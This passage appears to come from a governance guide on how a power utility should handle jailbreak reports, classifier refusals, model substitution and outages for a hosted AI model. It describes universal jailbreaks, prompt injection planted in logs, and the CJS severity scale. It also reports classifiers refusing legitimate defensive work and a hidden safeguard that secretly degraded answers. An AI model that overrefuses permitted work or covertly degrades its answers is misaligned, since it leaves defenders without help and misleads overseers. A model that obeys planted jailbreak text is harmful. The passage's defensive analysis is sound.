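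Dozens of other practitioners signed an open letter against the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports their view that models in this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". According to Moussouris, her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence about the models in general than about this jailbreak.

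Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that the researchers obtained little that an attacker could not get elsewhere, but it does not show how much further someone could have pushed the same bypass. That was closer to the officials' concern, since they reasoned that if US researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington research group CNAS, gives some support for this concern. It cites Anthropic's model card, which reports that the UK's AISI developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Still, the public evidence about Amazon's finding supports Anthropic, and the government has given less detail about its evidence than about its fears.

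### The safety margin and three kinds of jailbreak

A classifier cannot separate dangerous requests from harmless ones perfectly, so a developer has to decide which mistakes it prefers. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 for harmless to 100 for dangerous, and only requests that could really help an attacker should score above 60. If the developer blocked only requests scoring above 60, it would miss some dangerous ones that were scored too low, so it blocks everything above 30. The requests between 30 and 60 are the safety margin, which the developer blocks even though they are probably harmless.

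Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It also published a list of what its classifiers should block, which includes several kinds of work a utility might want done.

| Anthropic's category | Example relevant to a utility | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Sabotaging power or water equipment by digital means | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Assessing the security of industrial control systems | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
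| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Analysing logs and responding to incidents | Allow, and treat any block as an error |

Anthropic divides jailbreaks by how far past the classifier they get. A minor jailbreak unblocks requests in the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific dangerous behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. In June, Anthropic classified every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor.

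Counting jailbreaks is therefore a poor way to compare suppliers. A developer with a wide margin blocks more harmless requests, which gives researchers more chances to get past a block without obtaining anything dangerous. A competitor with no margin might have fewer reported jailbreaks, all of them serious.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, warn that a narrow jailbreak is still dangerous if it targets a high-risk subject. For example, a prompt that unlocked only reliable instructions for disabling Tarnwick's make of protective relay would be more dangerous to Tarnwick than many broader jailbreaks.

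Changing suppliers would not remove the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a recent universal jailbreak got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, and CNAS reports that AISI needed six hours to find one for GPT-5.5. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (October 2026) that its testers could bypass the safeguards on Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) cites a proof by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Tarnwick therefore learns very little from hearing that a jailbreak exists, and needs a way to judge how serious it is.

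### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

During the Fable 5 dispute, developers and officials had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic published a draft in early July, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0, which is for information only, to CJS-4, which is critical. Levels 1, 2 and 3 are low, medium and high. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

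- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if somebody misuses it.
- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
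- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, however, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or public it is. Otherwise, assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the model revealed a severe new flaw, if the developer had no quick fix, or if the jailbreak became more dangerous in combination with another. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the published examples. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour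 across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a prompt that produces a database attack from common tutorials is CJS-0.

Anthropic's example of the first rule is Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used logging program for Java software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, capability gain would have been high. But if the technique worked only on this flaw, breadth would have been 0, and if it was also secret and hard to use, the sum would have been low for something so dangerous. The assessors could then have raised the level, because they may do so for a new critical flaw in widely deployed software.

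If somebody used a jailbreak to get the same finding from a model today, the result would be CJS-0, even if the prompt were all over the internet and worked the first time. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but attackers have better tools than they had in 2021.

By Anthropic's tests, Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0, since weaker models could reproduce it. The scale might not have settled the dispute, because officials could have rejected the zero for capability gain. Capability gain is also the only axis that can end the scoring, which is a little convenient for Anthropic because it had just defended its model on that axis. The rule still makes sense for a developer deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, because blocking help that attackers can get elsewhere protects few people.

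Scoring a jailbreak by how much help it gives attackers beyond what open models offer makes less sense for an operator. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) put 1,849 cyber misuse prompts to a range of models. The leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer 44 percent of the time, while every closed frontier model did so less than 16 percent of the time. As open models improve, the score for a given jailbreak of a closed model will tend to fall because attackers could get the same help from an open one, but that does not make Tarnwick's substations any safer.

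### Criticism of the scale and its present status

Resilient Cyber's main criticism is that the four axes leave out the deployment. They do not cover which systems the jailbroken model can reach, what it can do there on its own, or what data it can read. A technique would therefore get the same CJS level on a shop's chatbot as on a model with access to production infrastructure.

Software security had a similar problem with CVSS, the usual scale for software flaws, which runs from 0 to 10. For years, US federal agencies used it to decide how soon to fix each flaw, but a high score did not show whether anyone was exploiting the flaw or whether the affected computer was exposed to the internet. CISA has since replaced that approach with SSVC, a decision procedure that takes such circumstances into account. Resilient Cyber expects that operators will have to add the missing context to jailbreak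 scores themselves, and that most will not.

The other complaint is that developers grade reports about their own models and look better if the grades are low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave raise it, though they welcome the scale and want other developers to join. They propose an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreaks, grade them and tell every affected developer. Resilient Cyber would prefer an existing body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance and is already drafting a broader scoring system for AI flaws. Resilient Cyber's author helped found that OWASP project and so has some stake in the choice.

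CNAS proposes four axes for the government to use. Three of them (universality, unlocks and diffusion) roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended task in which the model acts as an agent. Tarnwick should ask about depth even if the published score omits it, because a jailbreak that fails after one answer is much less dangerous when the model has tools.

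In late November 2026, Anthropic still called the CJS scale an early draft. Tarnwick can record a CJS level when a developer supplies one, but should not write into a contract or procedure that anything below CJS-3 needs no action.

### Whether misuse safeguards matter to monitoring

Some of Tarnwick's managers would rather leave jailbreaks entirely to the developer. They argue that misuse safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help, while Tarnwick's engineers want alarm summaries, which don't become less accurate when a stranger gets attack code from the same model.

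There is a good case for not treating a reported jailbreak as evidence that the deployment is less secure. When Amazon's researchers jailbroke Fable 5, its output to other users did not change. Many jailbreaks only get past a classifier, which would not have caught a forged maintenance note anyway. Resistance to one kind of hostile text is also a poor guide to resistance to another, as Choi and colleagues found when they compared injected instructions with false data.

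The security staff reply that both problems come from the same weakness, since in each case somebody writes text to make the model break its rules. Resilient Cyber likewise treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, which OWASP ranks as the top risk for applications that use language models. An outsider who can write to a log might also plant a jailbreak there without needing a login to the model.

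The strength of the reply depends on what failed. If a prompt got past the classifier and the model then answered as usual, Tarnwick has learned almost nothing about how the model reads logs. If the prompt got the model to act against its training, there is more reason to think that similar text in a log could mislead it. News stories may not make clear which happened, so Tarnwick should ask the developer. Either way, Tarnwick has reason to repeat the hostile-text tests, since the jailbreak alone doesn't show what their results would be.

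The managers also overlook the developer's response. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks. That requirement would conflict with a promise of zero retention. Anthropic's new classifier also blocked more harmless requests. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic plans to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. The model in Tarnwick's control room could then behave differently from the one Tarnwick's engineers tested, even if nobody had attacked Tarnwick.

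### Five questions for the operator

When a report arrives, Tarnwick's incident response manager first checks whether it concerns the company's model version and safeguards. A jailbreak of Fable 5 would mean little to a customer of Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. If the report is relevant, the manager answers five questions separately for each deployment.

1. Who can send prompts to this deployment? The list includes everyone who can type a question and everyone who can write text that the model will read. A bypass that needs a long conversation is hard to carry out through a log entry, but easy for a contractor with a chat window.
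2. What tools and data would a bypassed model reach? The manager goes by the permissions actually in force and any authorisation gate, not by the instructions in the prompt, which a bypassed model may ignore.
3. Does any compliance claim rest on the safeguard? Tarnwick may have told an auditor or customer that the model cannot give users attack instructions, or that it will not show restricted files. If such a claim has no other support, it needs correcting even if nobody has used the jailbreak against the company.
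4. Whom should Tarnwick notify? It should tell the developer if it found the jailbreak itself or has seen someone try it, and tell the staff who own the affected systems. A jailbreak elsewhere is not by itself an incident at Tarnwick, but an attempt on its own deployment may be, and the legal deadlines could then apply.
5. What should Tarnwick record? The file needs the time the company learned of the report, the source, the model version, any CJS level and who assigned it, the answers to the first four questions, the decision and the name of the person who made it. It should also have a date for checking the decision again.

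Reporting a jailbreak to the developer can be difficult. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route for doing so, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Anthropic's channel for Fable 5, on the platform HackerOne, is the most open, since anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement and may report the same technique to other developers. In July a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports to CERT/CC, which has long coordinated fixes to software flaws. Tarnwick would do better to have a named security contact in its contract and use these channels as a backup.

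Staff should not email a working jailbreak to each other while they discuss it, since one restricted copy is enough for testing. Tarnwick should also get the developer's written permission before trying the technique, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that probing a model for harmful answers breaches developers' usage policies.

Tarnwick uses the answers to decide whether to continue, restrict or suspend the deployment. If outsiders can send prompts and a jailbroken model could reach something valuable, Tarnwick should restrict the deployment before it knows whether the jailbreak works there. It can restore access the next day if the report proves wrong.

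Some findings that matter to an operator have no severity level. Anthropic does not assign one to techniques that reveal a model's system prompt, the standing instructions behind every conversation, because it does not regard them as a cybersecurity risk. Tarnwick's instructions might describe which log fields the model should treat as untrusted and how to recognise a genuine approval. An outsider who obtained them could write more effective hostile text, so Tarnwick should ask the same five questions about such a report.

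### One jailbreak, two decisions at Tarnwick

Suppose a researcher publishes a universal jailbreak for Tarnwick's model. It works on the first attempt and in long agent tasks. The developer confirms the jailbreak and assigns it CJS-4. Tarnwick's US subsidiary uses the model in two places.

The first deployment summarises equipment alarms for the control room. Nobody types questions into it, because software assembles the prompt from exported alarms and substitutes a label for any text an outsider could have written. The model can only read the exported data and open visibly labelled tickets. The subsidiary's compliance file relies on the ordinary alarm list and the protective relays, which work without the model, and contains no claims about the developer's safeguards.

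The incident response manager decides to keep using the model, because an outsider has almost no way to deliver the jailbreak and a jailbroken model could do little beyond writing a false summary or a misleading ticket, which the company already treats as possible. The manager tells the control room and the head of security, asks the developer whether a new version is coming, and sets a date for the review. That week, with the developer's permission, the engineers repeat the hostile-text tests, placing the published text in log fields to see whether the summaries change. If the summaries change, the manager will reconsider.

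The second deployment is a chat window that 180 employees and 40 contractors use to ask about device manuals and past incidents. The model's search tool has its own account, which can open every network diagram and configuration file. The model is instructed to show protected files only to authorised staff. The access records for CIP-004 cite that instruction as a control, and a customer questionnaire states that the developer's safeguards prevent misuse by insiders.

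Here the manager restricts the deployment within the hour by disconnecting the search tool and closing the chat window to contractors. Otherwise, a contractor could type the published prompt, ask for files he has no right to see, and then ask how to attack the equipment they describe. The jailbreak may not defeat Tarnwick's own instruction, but the company has no test result to confirm that. Security staff search the saved conversations for the published text and check which protected files the tool has opened, and for whom. If they find an attempt, they start the incident procedure. The compliance manager corrects the questionnaire and takes the gap in the access records to the lawyers, because that control was already too weak before Monday.

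The developer blocks the technique by Thursday, but the next jailbreak would create the same problem, so the manager keeps the search tool disconnected until the engineers rebuild it to search with the permissions of the person asking. After that, a contractor who gets past all of the model's safeguards can open only the files he could have opened himself. He could still ask the model how to attack equipment he already knows about, so contractors get the chat window back only for questions about manuals. Their conversations are logged, and the security staff review them weekly.

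## Preparing for refusals, substituted models and loss of access

When a developer tightens its safeguards after a jailbreak, the new filters also block some legitimate requests. The model may refuse a question from Tarnwick's staff during an incident, a weaker model may answer in place of the one they tested, or the whole service may become unavailable, as Fable 5 was for nearly three weeks in June 2026.

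### Which requests a classifier may block

Anthropic's categories for Fable 5 allow log analysis and incident response but not security assessments of industrial control systems. The high-risk list includes PLCs and two protocols common on power grids, DNP3 and IEC 61850. Tarnwick's requests include some that are allowed and some that are not.

| Request from Tarnwick's staff | Anthropic's category | Likely result |
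|---|---|---|
| Explain forty equipment alarms from a storm | Outside the cyber categories | An answer |
| Review a night of failed logins | Benign (log analysis) | Usually an answer, with some false blocks |
| Work out what a script found on a PLC does | Benign (reverse engineering of malware) | An answer or a false block, because debugging malware is prohibited |
| List every Tarnwick server that the internet can reach | Low-risk dual use | Often a block |
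| Test whether a stranger could send commands to a relay over DNP3 | High-risk dual use | A block |
| Write commands that would open a substation's breakers, for a training exercise | Prohibited | A block |

Some requests fit two categories. Suppose an intruder is sending DNP3 commands to a breaker controller, and an engineer asks what the intruder could do next and how to stop the attack. This is incident response, which Anthropic wants to allow, but it also asks for an explanation of how to misuse a grid protocol, and the intruder could type the same words. The classifier has only the text and cannot check who the engineer works for.

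At the June launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards intervened in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. A utility's security staff should expect a much higher rate. If 4 percent of all sessions concerned security and the classifiers stopped all of those and no others, the average would still be below 5 percent, but a security team would never get an answer from Fable.

Early users reported similar behavior. CSO Online's *Anthropic releases Mythos-class Fable 5 model with safeguards for cyber risks* (2026) reports that Rob T. Lee of SANS saw his routine incident response and forensic tasks go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. O'Connor's *SANS Threat Analysis Rundown in Review* (2026) describes weeks of testing in which any hint of security caused the same switch, as did some questions unrelated to security.

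*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 percent between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's early testing. If the classifiers used to stop 30 of every 100 questions from Tarnwick's analysts, they might now stop 12, but Anthropic measured the drop among its general users, not utilities. Fable 5.2 still blocks exploit writing and penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a system.

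Tarnwick could also apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. The security analysts would get more answers, but so would a resentful contractor with access. Tarnwick should therefore limit access to a few named people. Mythos would have been little help in June, because Anthropic suspended it along with Fable.

### The "safety penalty"

*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), a post for Cisco's threat research group Talos, is named after the time defenders lose when safeguards block legitimate security work. After each refusal, an analyst has to do the task by hand, while an attacker can switch to an open-weight model that doesn't refuse. Bianco thinks that this friction was worth accepting while frontier models reasoned much better than open-weight ones, but that most of this advantage has gone.

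The main evidence comes from Hugging Face, which an OpenAI model attacked in July. When the company asked its usual cloud model to help with the forensic investigation, the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, delayed the company's response, though Bianco doesn't say by how long. He also points out that Hugging Face, unlike a power company, hosts open models as its business, so it could switch at short notice.

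This is one case, and Cisco has a commercial interest in it because it sells security products and Talos sells incident response services. Scale Labs offers broader evidence from a study of conversations in which every request came from a legitimate defensive context. Models refused 12.2 percent of the requests outright, including 34.3 percent of those for malware analysis and 43.8 percent of those for system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them).

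An attacker who avoids closed models to escape their refusals may end up with a less capable model, so Bianco's claim that attackers face no penalty at all is too strong. In the Frenos tests of attack planning, the best open-weight model succeeded less than half as often as the three leading models.

Anthropic knew that Fable 5's wide safety margin would frustrate honest users, but accepting this let it release the model's other abilities to everyone, and sooner. Fable 5 launched with almost every biology query blocked, and Anthropic accepted the false blocks because misuse could be catastrophic. It also considers an answer from Opus 4.8 far better than a refusal.

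These are good reasons for a developer, which has to consider every utility that an attacker might use its model against. They are little comfort to Tarnwick, which gets most of its false blocks during an attack. Tarnwick cannot adjust the classifiers, but it can measure their effect. Cisco Talos recommends starting with an audit of refusals. The engineers could send the model 100 questions from past incidents and count the refusals for each type of task. Even if the model refused none, the true refusal rate could be as high as 3 percent. They should repeat the audit regularly, because Anthropic warns that its classifiers may change.

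### Refusals that look like success

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, its documentation for Fable 5.1 and several other models, explains that a refusal has the same status code as a successful answer. A field in the response gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping, and often there is no text. Software that watches for errors will therefore not detect the refusal.

Suppose Tarnwick's software prints whatever the model returns under the heading "Events overnight". During a real attack, the logs are full of hostile commands, the classifier blocks the request, and the page comes out blank. The morning shift concludes that nothing happened. The software should check why the model stopped after every request and, if it refused, print a plain warning saying so. It should also discard any partial text, because a refusal can arrive halfway through an answer.

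Tarnwick could also cause refusals by trying to please its auditors. Anthropic blocks requests to write out the model's internal reasoning, and recommends no fallback model for such requests. If a compliance officer added a "reasoning" field to the summary form, the model might refuse to write any summaries. Tarnwick can instead ask for the evidence behind each finding, which is more useful to an auditor.

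### When a weaker model takes over

A customer can have refused requests sent automatically to another model, which is normally Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests to Fable. Anthropic states in its Fable 5 system card that Fable therefore performs much like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Tarnwick might choose Fable for its test results on transformer faults but get Opus 4.8 when it needs help with a cyber intrusion. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 for the same reason, so published scores may not reveal the difference.

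Performance on ordinary tasks can also suffer. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, although the two are the same model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that intervened in tasks with no security content. It also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model.

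An outsider who can write in a log might add text that resembles an exploit, and the classifier may then pass the whole night's entries to the weaker model. The service can keep the conversation on that model for about an hour. Tarnwick's testers should add such text to their hostile cases. Sending equipment alarms and security logs in separate requests would at least keep an entry on the public website from affecting the summary of transformer alarms.

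Customers can let Anthropic choose the fallback or name up to three models. Anthropic does not publish its default fallback for each model and may change it, so Tarnwick should name a model that its engineers have tested. Each response includes the name of the model that produced it, which Tarnwick should print on the summary and keep in the log.

Automatic fallback also has gaps. It responds only to refusals, so an overloaded server still returns an error. If the first model refuses and the fallback model is overloaded, the customer gets the original refusal. Fallback also does not work for requests sent in batches, which would be a natural way to process a night's logs. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for its testing tool, warns that the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms ignore the setting. Anthropic now supports it on one of its Google Cloud services, but a utility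 that buys through a cloud company should check that it works there before relying on it.

### Safeguards that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with one set of safeguards that did not notify users. They applied to requests about developing frontier language models, and Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic (Fortune, 2026). *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the system card, which says Anthropic would make Fable less effective on such requests rather than pass them to another model. It could do this by, for example, altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. Ready objected that a user who got a bad answer could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem had no solution, or a hidden policy had affected the answer.

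The day after the launch, Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 from that week, although the restriction itself remained. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it and it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and ready sooner, with few false blocks. It called its decision to hide the safeguard the wrong tradeoff and apologised.

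The safeguard was never aimed at alarm summaries. A Tarnwick engineer who asked Fable to help adapt an open-weight model as a backup would be more likely to encounter it, because ordinary machine-learning work can also trigger its visible version.

The episode matters to Tarnwick because a test result applies only to the configuration that the engineers tested. Suppose the model missed 1 percent of intrusions in testing, and the developer later weakened its answers to some security questions without notice, so that it missed 10 percent of the intrusions those questions concerned. Tarnwick's file would still list 1 percent, and the version number would be the same. An engineer investigating a missed intrusion would have no reason to suspect that the developer had changed the model's answers. When a substitution is visible, engineers can at least see in the log which answers came from another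 model.

Tarnwick can rerun a fixed set of old cases every week to look for hidden changes, but this will probably miss a narrow one. If a change affected 0.03 percent of requests at random, a set of 100 cases would have about a 3 percent chance of including an affected one. So the contract should require the developer to disclose any measure that deliberately makes answers worse.

### Nineteen days without service

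The US export control order kept Fable 5 out of service from the evening of 12 June to 1 July, or about 19 days. A customer that needed it all year would have had it for 346 of 365 days, or 94.8 percent of the time. Customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms may have waited longer, since Anthropic gave a return date only for its own services.

| Availability | Time without service in a year |
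|---|---|
| 99.99% | 53 minutes |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours |
| 99% | 3.7 days |
| 94.8% | 19 days |

Suppose Tarnwick requires 99.99 percent from the basic alarm list, because an unseen alarm can lead to a power cut within minutes, and 99 percent from the summaries, which save time but which staff can do without for a while. At 94.8 percent, the hosted model fails both requirements. Its 5.2 percent failure rate is more than 500 times the 0.01 percent allowed for the alarm list.

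The yearly percentage also doesn't show that the outage lasted 19 days in a row. If Tarnwick has six serious incidents a year at random times, there is about a 27 percent chance that at least one falls within a given 19-day period. If an outage like this happened once in five years, average availability would be about 99 percent, close to the target for summaries, but the control room would still have to work without them for all 19 days.

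A careful utility would have lost little in June, because Fable 5 was three days old and nobody could have finished testing it. A similar order against an established model would do far more damage, and it could affect Tarnwick's subsidiaries differently. The June order barred only foreign persons, so if a developer could check nationality, the US subsidiary might keep the model while the EU subsidiary and the US subsidiary's foreign employees lost it.

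A second model would help a great deal if it failed independently of the first. If the first is unavailable 5.2 percent of the time, or 19 days a year, and the second 1 percent, both would be unavailable about 0.05 percent of the time, or less than five hours a year. But one cause might make both unavailable. If a quarter of those 19 days came from orders or network failures that affected both models, Tarnwick would have neither for almost five days.

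### Dependence in both directions

*Load-Bearing*, the December 2026 study from the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, is about this kind of shared failure. Pendleton and colleagues point out that infrastructure is coming to depend on AI, whose data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications. A large power cut might also disable Tarnwick's network link to the model it wanted to use to help restore power.

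They are also concerned that investment in AI is now going to a small group of companies. In 2024 the same three researchers warned about society's similar reliance on a handful of cloud companies, and several large outages have since supported that warning. They expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer chances for a person to step in or reverse a decision. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems that they still struggle with.

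They conclude that resilience measures should come now, before changing course becomes difficult and very expensive. They argue from experience with earlier technologies, which does not show how likely a serious failure is. The argument is persuasive on staffing, though, because Tarnwick can replace a lost contract within weeks but would need years to replace experienced control-room engineers who left because the summaries seemed good enough.

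### Four fallbacks compared

The costs below are Tarnwick's own planning assumptions.

| Fallback | Assumed cost | What it covers | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second developer's model | 12 weeks of engineers' time to test it, then usage fees | Refusals and withdrawal by one developer | Another company receives telemetry, and one order may affect both |
| An open-weight model on site | $300,000 for computers, plus one full-time engineer | Refusals, withdrawal and loss of the internet | Weaker answers, and Tarnwick must secure and maintain it |
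| Conventional alarms | Four weeks a year to keep the rules current | Loss of every model | More alarms than staff can read in a storm |
| Trained staff | One shift a month without the model, and extra people on call | Loss of every model, and alarms that no rule explains | Fatigue in a long outage, and fading skills if practice stops |

The second developer's model is cheap to run. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens (pieces of text that a model reads) and $40 per million output tokens. If Tarnwick sent 20 million tokens a day and received half a million, it would pay $180 a day, or about $66,000 a year. Sending 2 percent of the traffic to a standby model at similar prices would cost about $1,300 a year. Nearly all of the expense is testing, which Tarnwick cannot skip because the instructions that protect one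 model from planted text may fail on another. The second developer may also block the same questions as the first.

An open-weight model keeps working when the internet connection fails, and no government or developer can switch off a copy that Tarnwick already holds. But it may still have safeguards. O'Connor warns that Chinese open-weight models have guardrails shaped by their government's political sensitivities. An attacker could stop the analysis of a malware sample by planting text in it that triggers these guardrails. A model with few safeguards brings back the problem of the resentful contractor.

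Conventional alarms and trained staff cover the most situations. Tarnwick needs both anyway, because its argument under the AI Act relies on alarms and relays that work without the model. But they can't handle as much volume as the model, which is why Tarnwick bought it. If the summaries save six staff hours on each of two daily shifts, Tarnwick would need staff available for 228 extra hours of work during a 19-day outage.

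Tarnwick should therefore build up its alarms and staff first and make sure that nothing essential to safety needs a language model. It should then buy a tested second model for security questions, where refusals are most likely. An on-site model is worth its price only if drills show that staff cannot cope without one when the internet is down.

### A drill with pass criteria

Tarnwick runs the drill twice a year in its training room, using a replay of a storm night with six faults and one intrusion added. The regular shift continues in the real control room, so a real fault will still be noticed. The crew in the training room know it is a drill but not what will fail.

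1. At the start, the model works normally.
2. After an hour, the organisers return a refusal with no text in place of the security summary.
3. Half an hour later, answers begin to come from a different model, which the response names.
4. After two hours, the organisers cut the connection to both hosted models. The crew work without them for the remaining ten hours.

| What the organisers check | Pass mark |
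|---|---|
| Refused summary | The screen shows a refusal warning within one minute, never a blank page |
| Substituted model | Every answer carries the name of the model that wrote it |
| Loss of connection | The shift leader announces it and starts the fallback procedure within five minutes |
| Injected faults | The crew find all six from the alarm list, each within 15 minutes |
| Intrusion | An analyst identifies it within 30 minutes and opens an incident record |
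| Data handling | No protected file goes to a supplier that is not on the approved list |
| Return to service | Staff review the alarms from the outage before they rely on summaries again |

Tarnwick treats a miss on any line as a failure, fixes the cause and repeats that part within a month. A pass is limited evidence, because a crew that finds six faults out of six could still miss more than a third of them in the long run. A 12-hour exercise is also little evidence of how a crew would manage in the second week of an outage. So once a year, each control room works without summaries for five ordinary days, and managers record the overtime and the number of alarms still unread at the end of each shift. If the backlog grows every day, the crew could not have kept up through June.

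## Building the assurance case and keeping it valid

By this stage Tarnwick has test results, drill reports, answers from suppliers and several months of logs. The assurance case has to explain why the company thinks the model is safe enough to use, because a regulator couldn't tell that from these records alone. Tarnwick has to revise the case whenever something it depends on changes.

### The parts of an assurance case

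An assurance case starts with a claim about one use of a system. "The model is safe" is too broad to defend, because the same model may be safe for summarising alarms and unsafe for changing a firewall. The writer divides the claim into smaller sub-claims until test results or other evidence can support each one directly. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, but AI researchers sometimes leave it out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published template that lists evidence under the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but gives no reasoning to connect the two.

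Most arguments also rest on assumptions. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) advises writing these out as claims that need their own evidence. A writer who deals with a list of hazards one by one, for instance, also has to claim that the list is complete. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the example of an insulin pump whose makers had listed three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. The argument looked complete until a reviewer presented evidence of a fourth hazard, allergic reactions.

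Some doubts about an assurance case always remain. Bloomfield and Rushby accept a case only if its writers have identified these doubts, examined each one and consciously decided to tolerate it.

### From reactor fires to AI models

Engineers usually call an assurance case about safety a "safety case". Hawkins traces the idea to a series of British disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. According to Feakins and colleagues, the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Makers of trains, cars, aircraft and medical devices now write them too.

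AI developers took up the idea of safety cases in about 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety policies, and AISI has made them a research programme. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes one common type, the inability argument, which claims that a model lacks the skill to cause some harm. This argument is little use to Tarnwick, which wants a skilled model. Its own case has to show that the surrounding controls prevent harm the model is capable of causing.

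Feakins and colleagues object that most AI assurance cases are started after the model is finished and rely on testers having found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and testing is only one step. Tarnwick cannot influence how the developer trains the model, but it can write a first draft of the case before building the monitoring system, when it can still change the design if a sub-claim is weak.

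A utility would struggle to build its assurance case by attaching the AI developer's case and adding a page of its own, because developers do not currently supply cases that customers can build into their own. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe a 12-week exercise, done only on paper, for an invented robot maker that wanted to use Google's Gemini 2.5. They started from Google DeepMind's published case about scheming (a model secretly working against its developer) and found objections they could not answer, partly because the case did not fit the company's use. They made progress by narrowing the use from the whole company to programming by one team, adding controls, and deciding whether to invest further in controls and evidence instead of whether to deploy.

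### Confirmation bias, old evidence and false precision

In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) says his inquiry found that the manufacturer had written the case without help from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and that few of them knew it existed. It also found that 40 percent of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, were still open or poorly controlled when officials signed off the case.

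Haddon-Cave thinks the writers set out to show that the aircraft was safe and so did not look hard for reasons why it might not be. Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. According to Hawkins, she objects that such arguments encourage confirmation bias, the habit of seeking evidence for a conclusion already reached. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases themselves, find this criticism credible but reject others.

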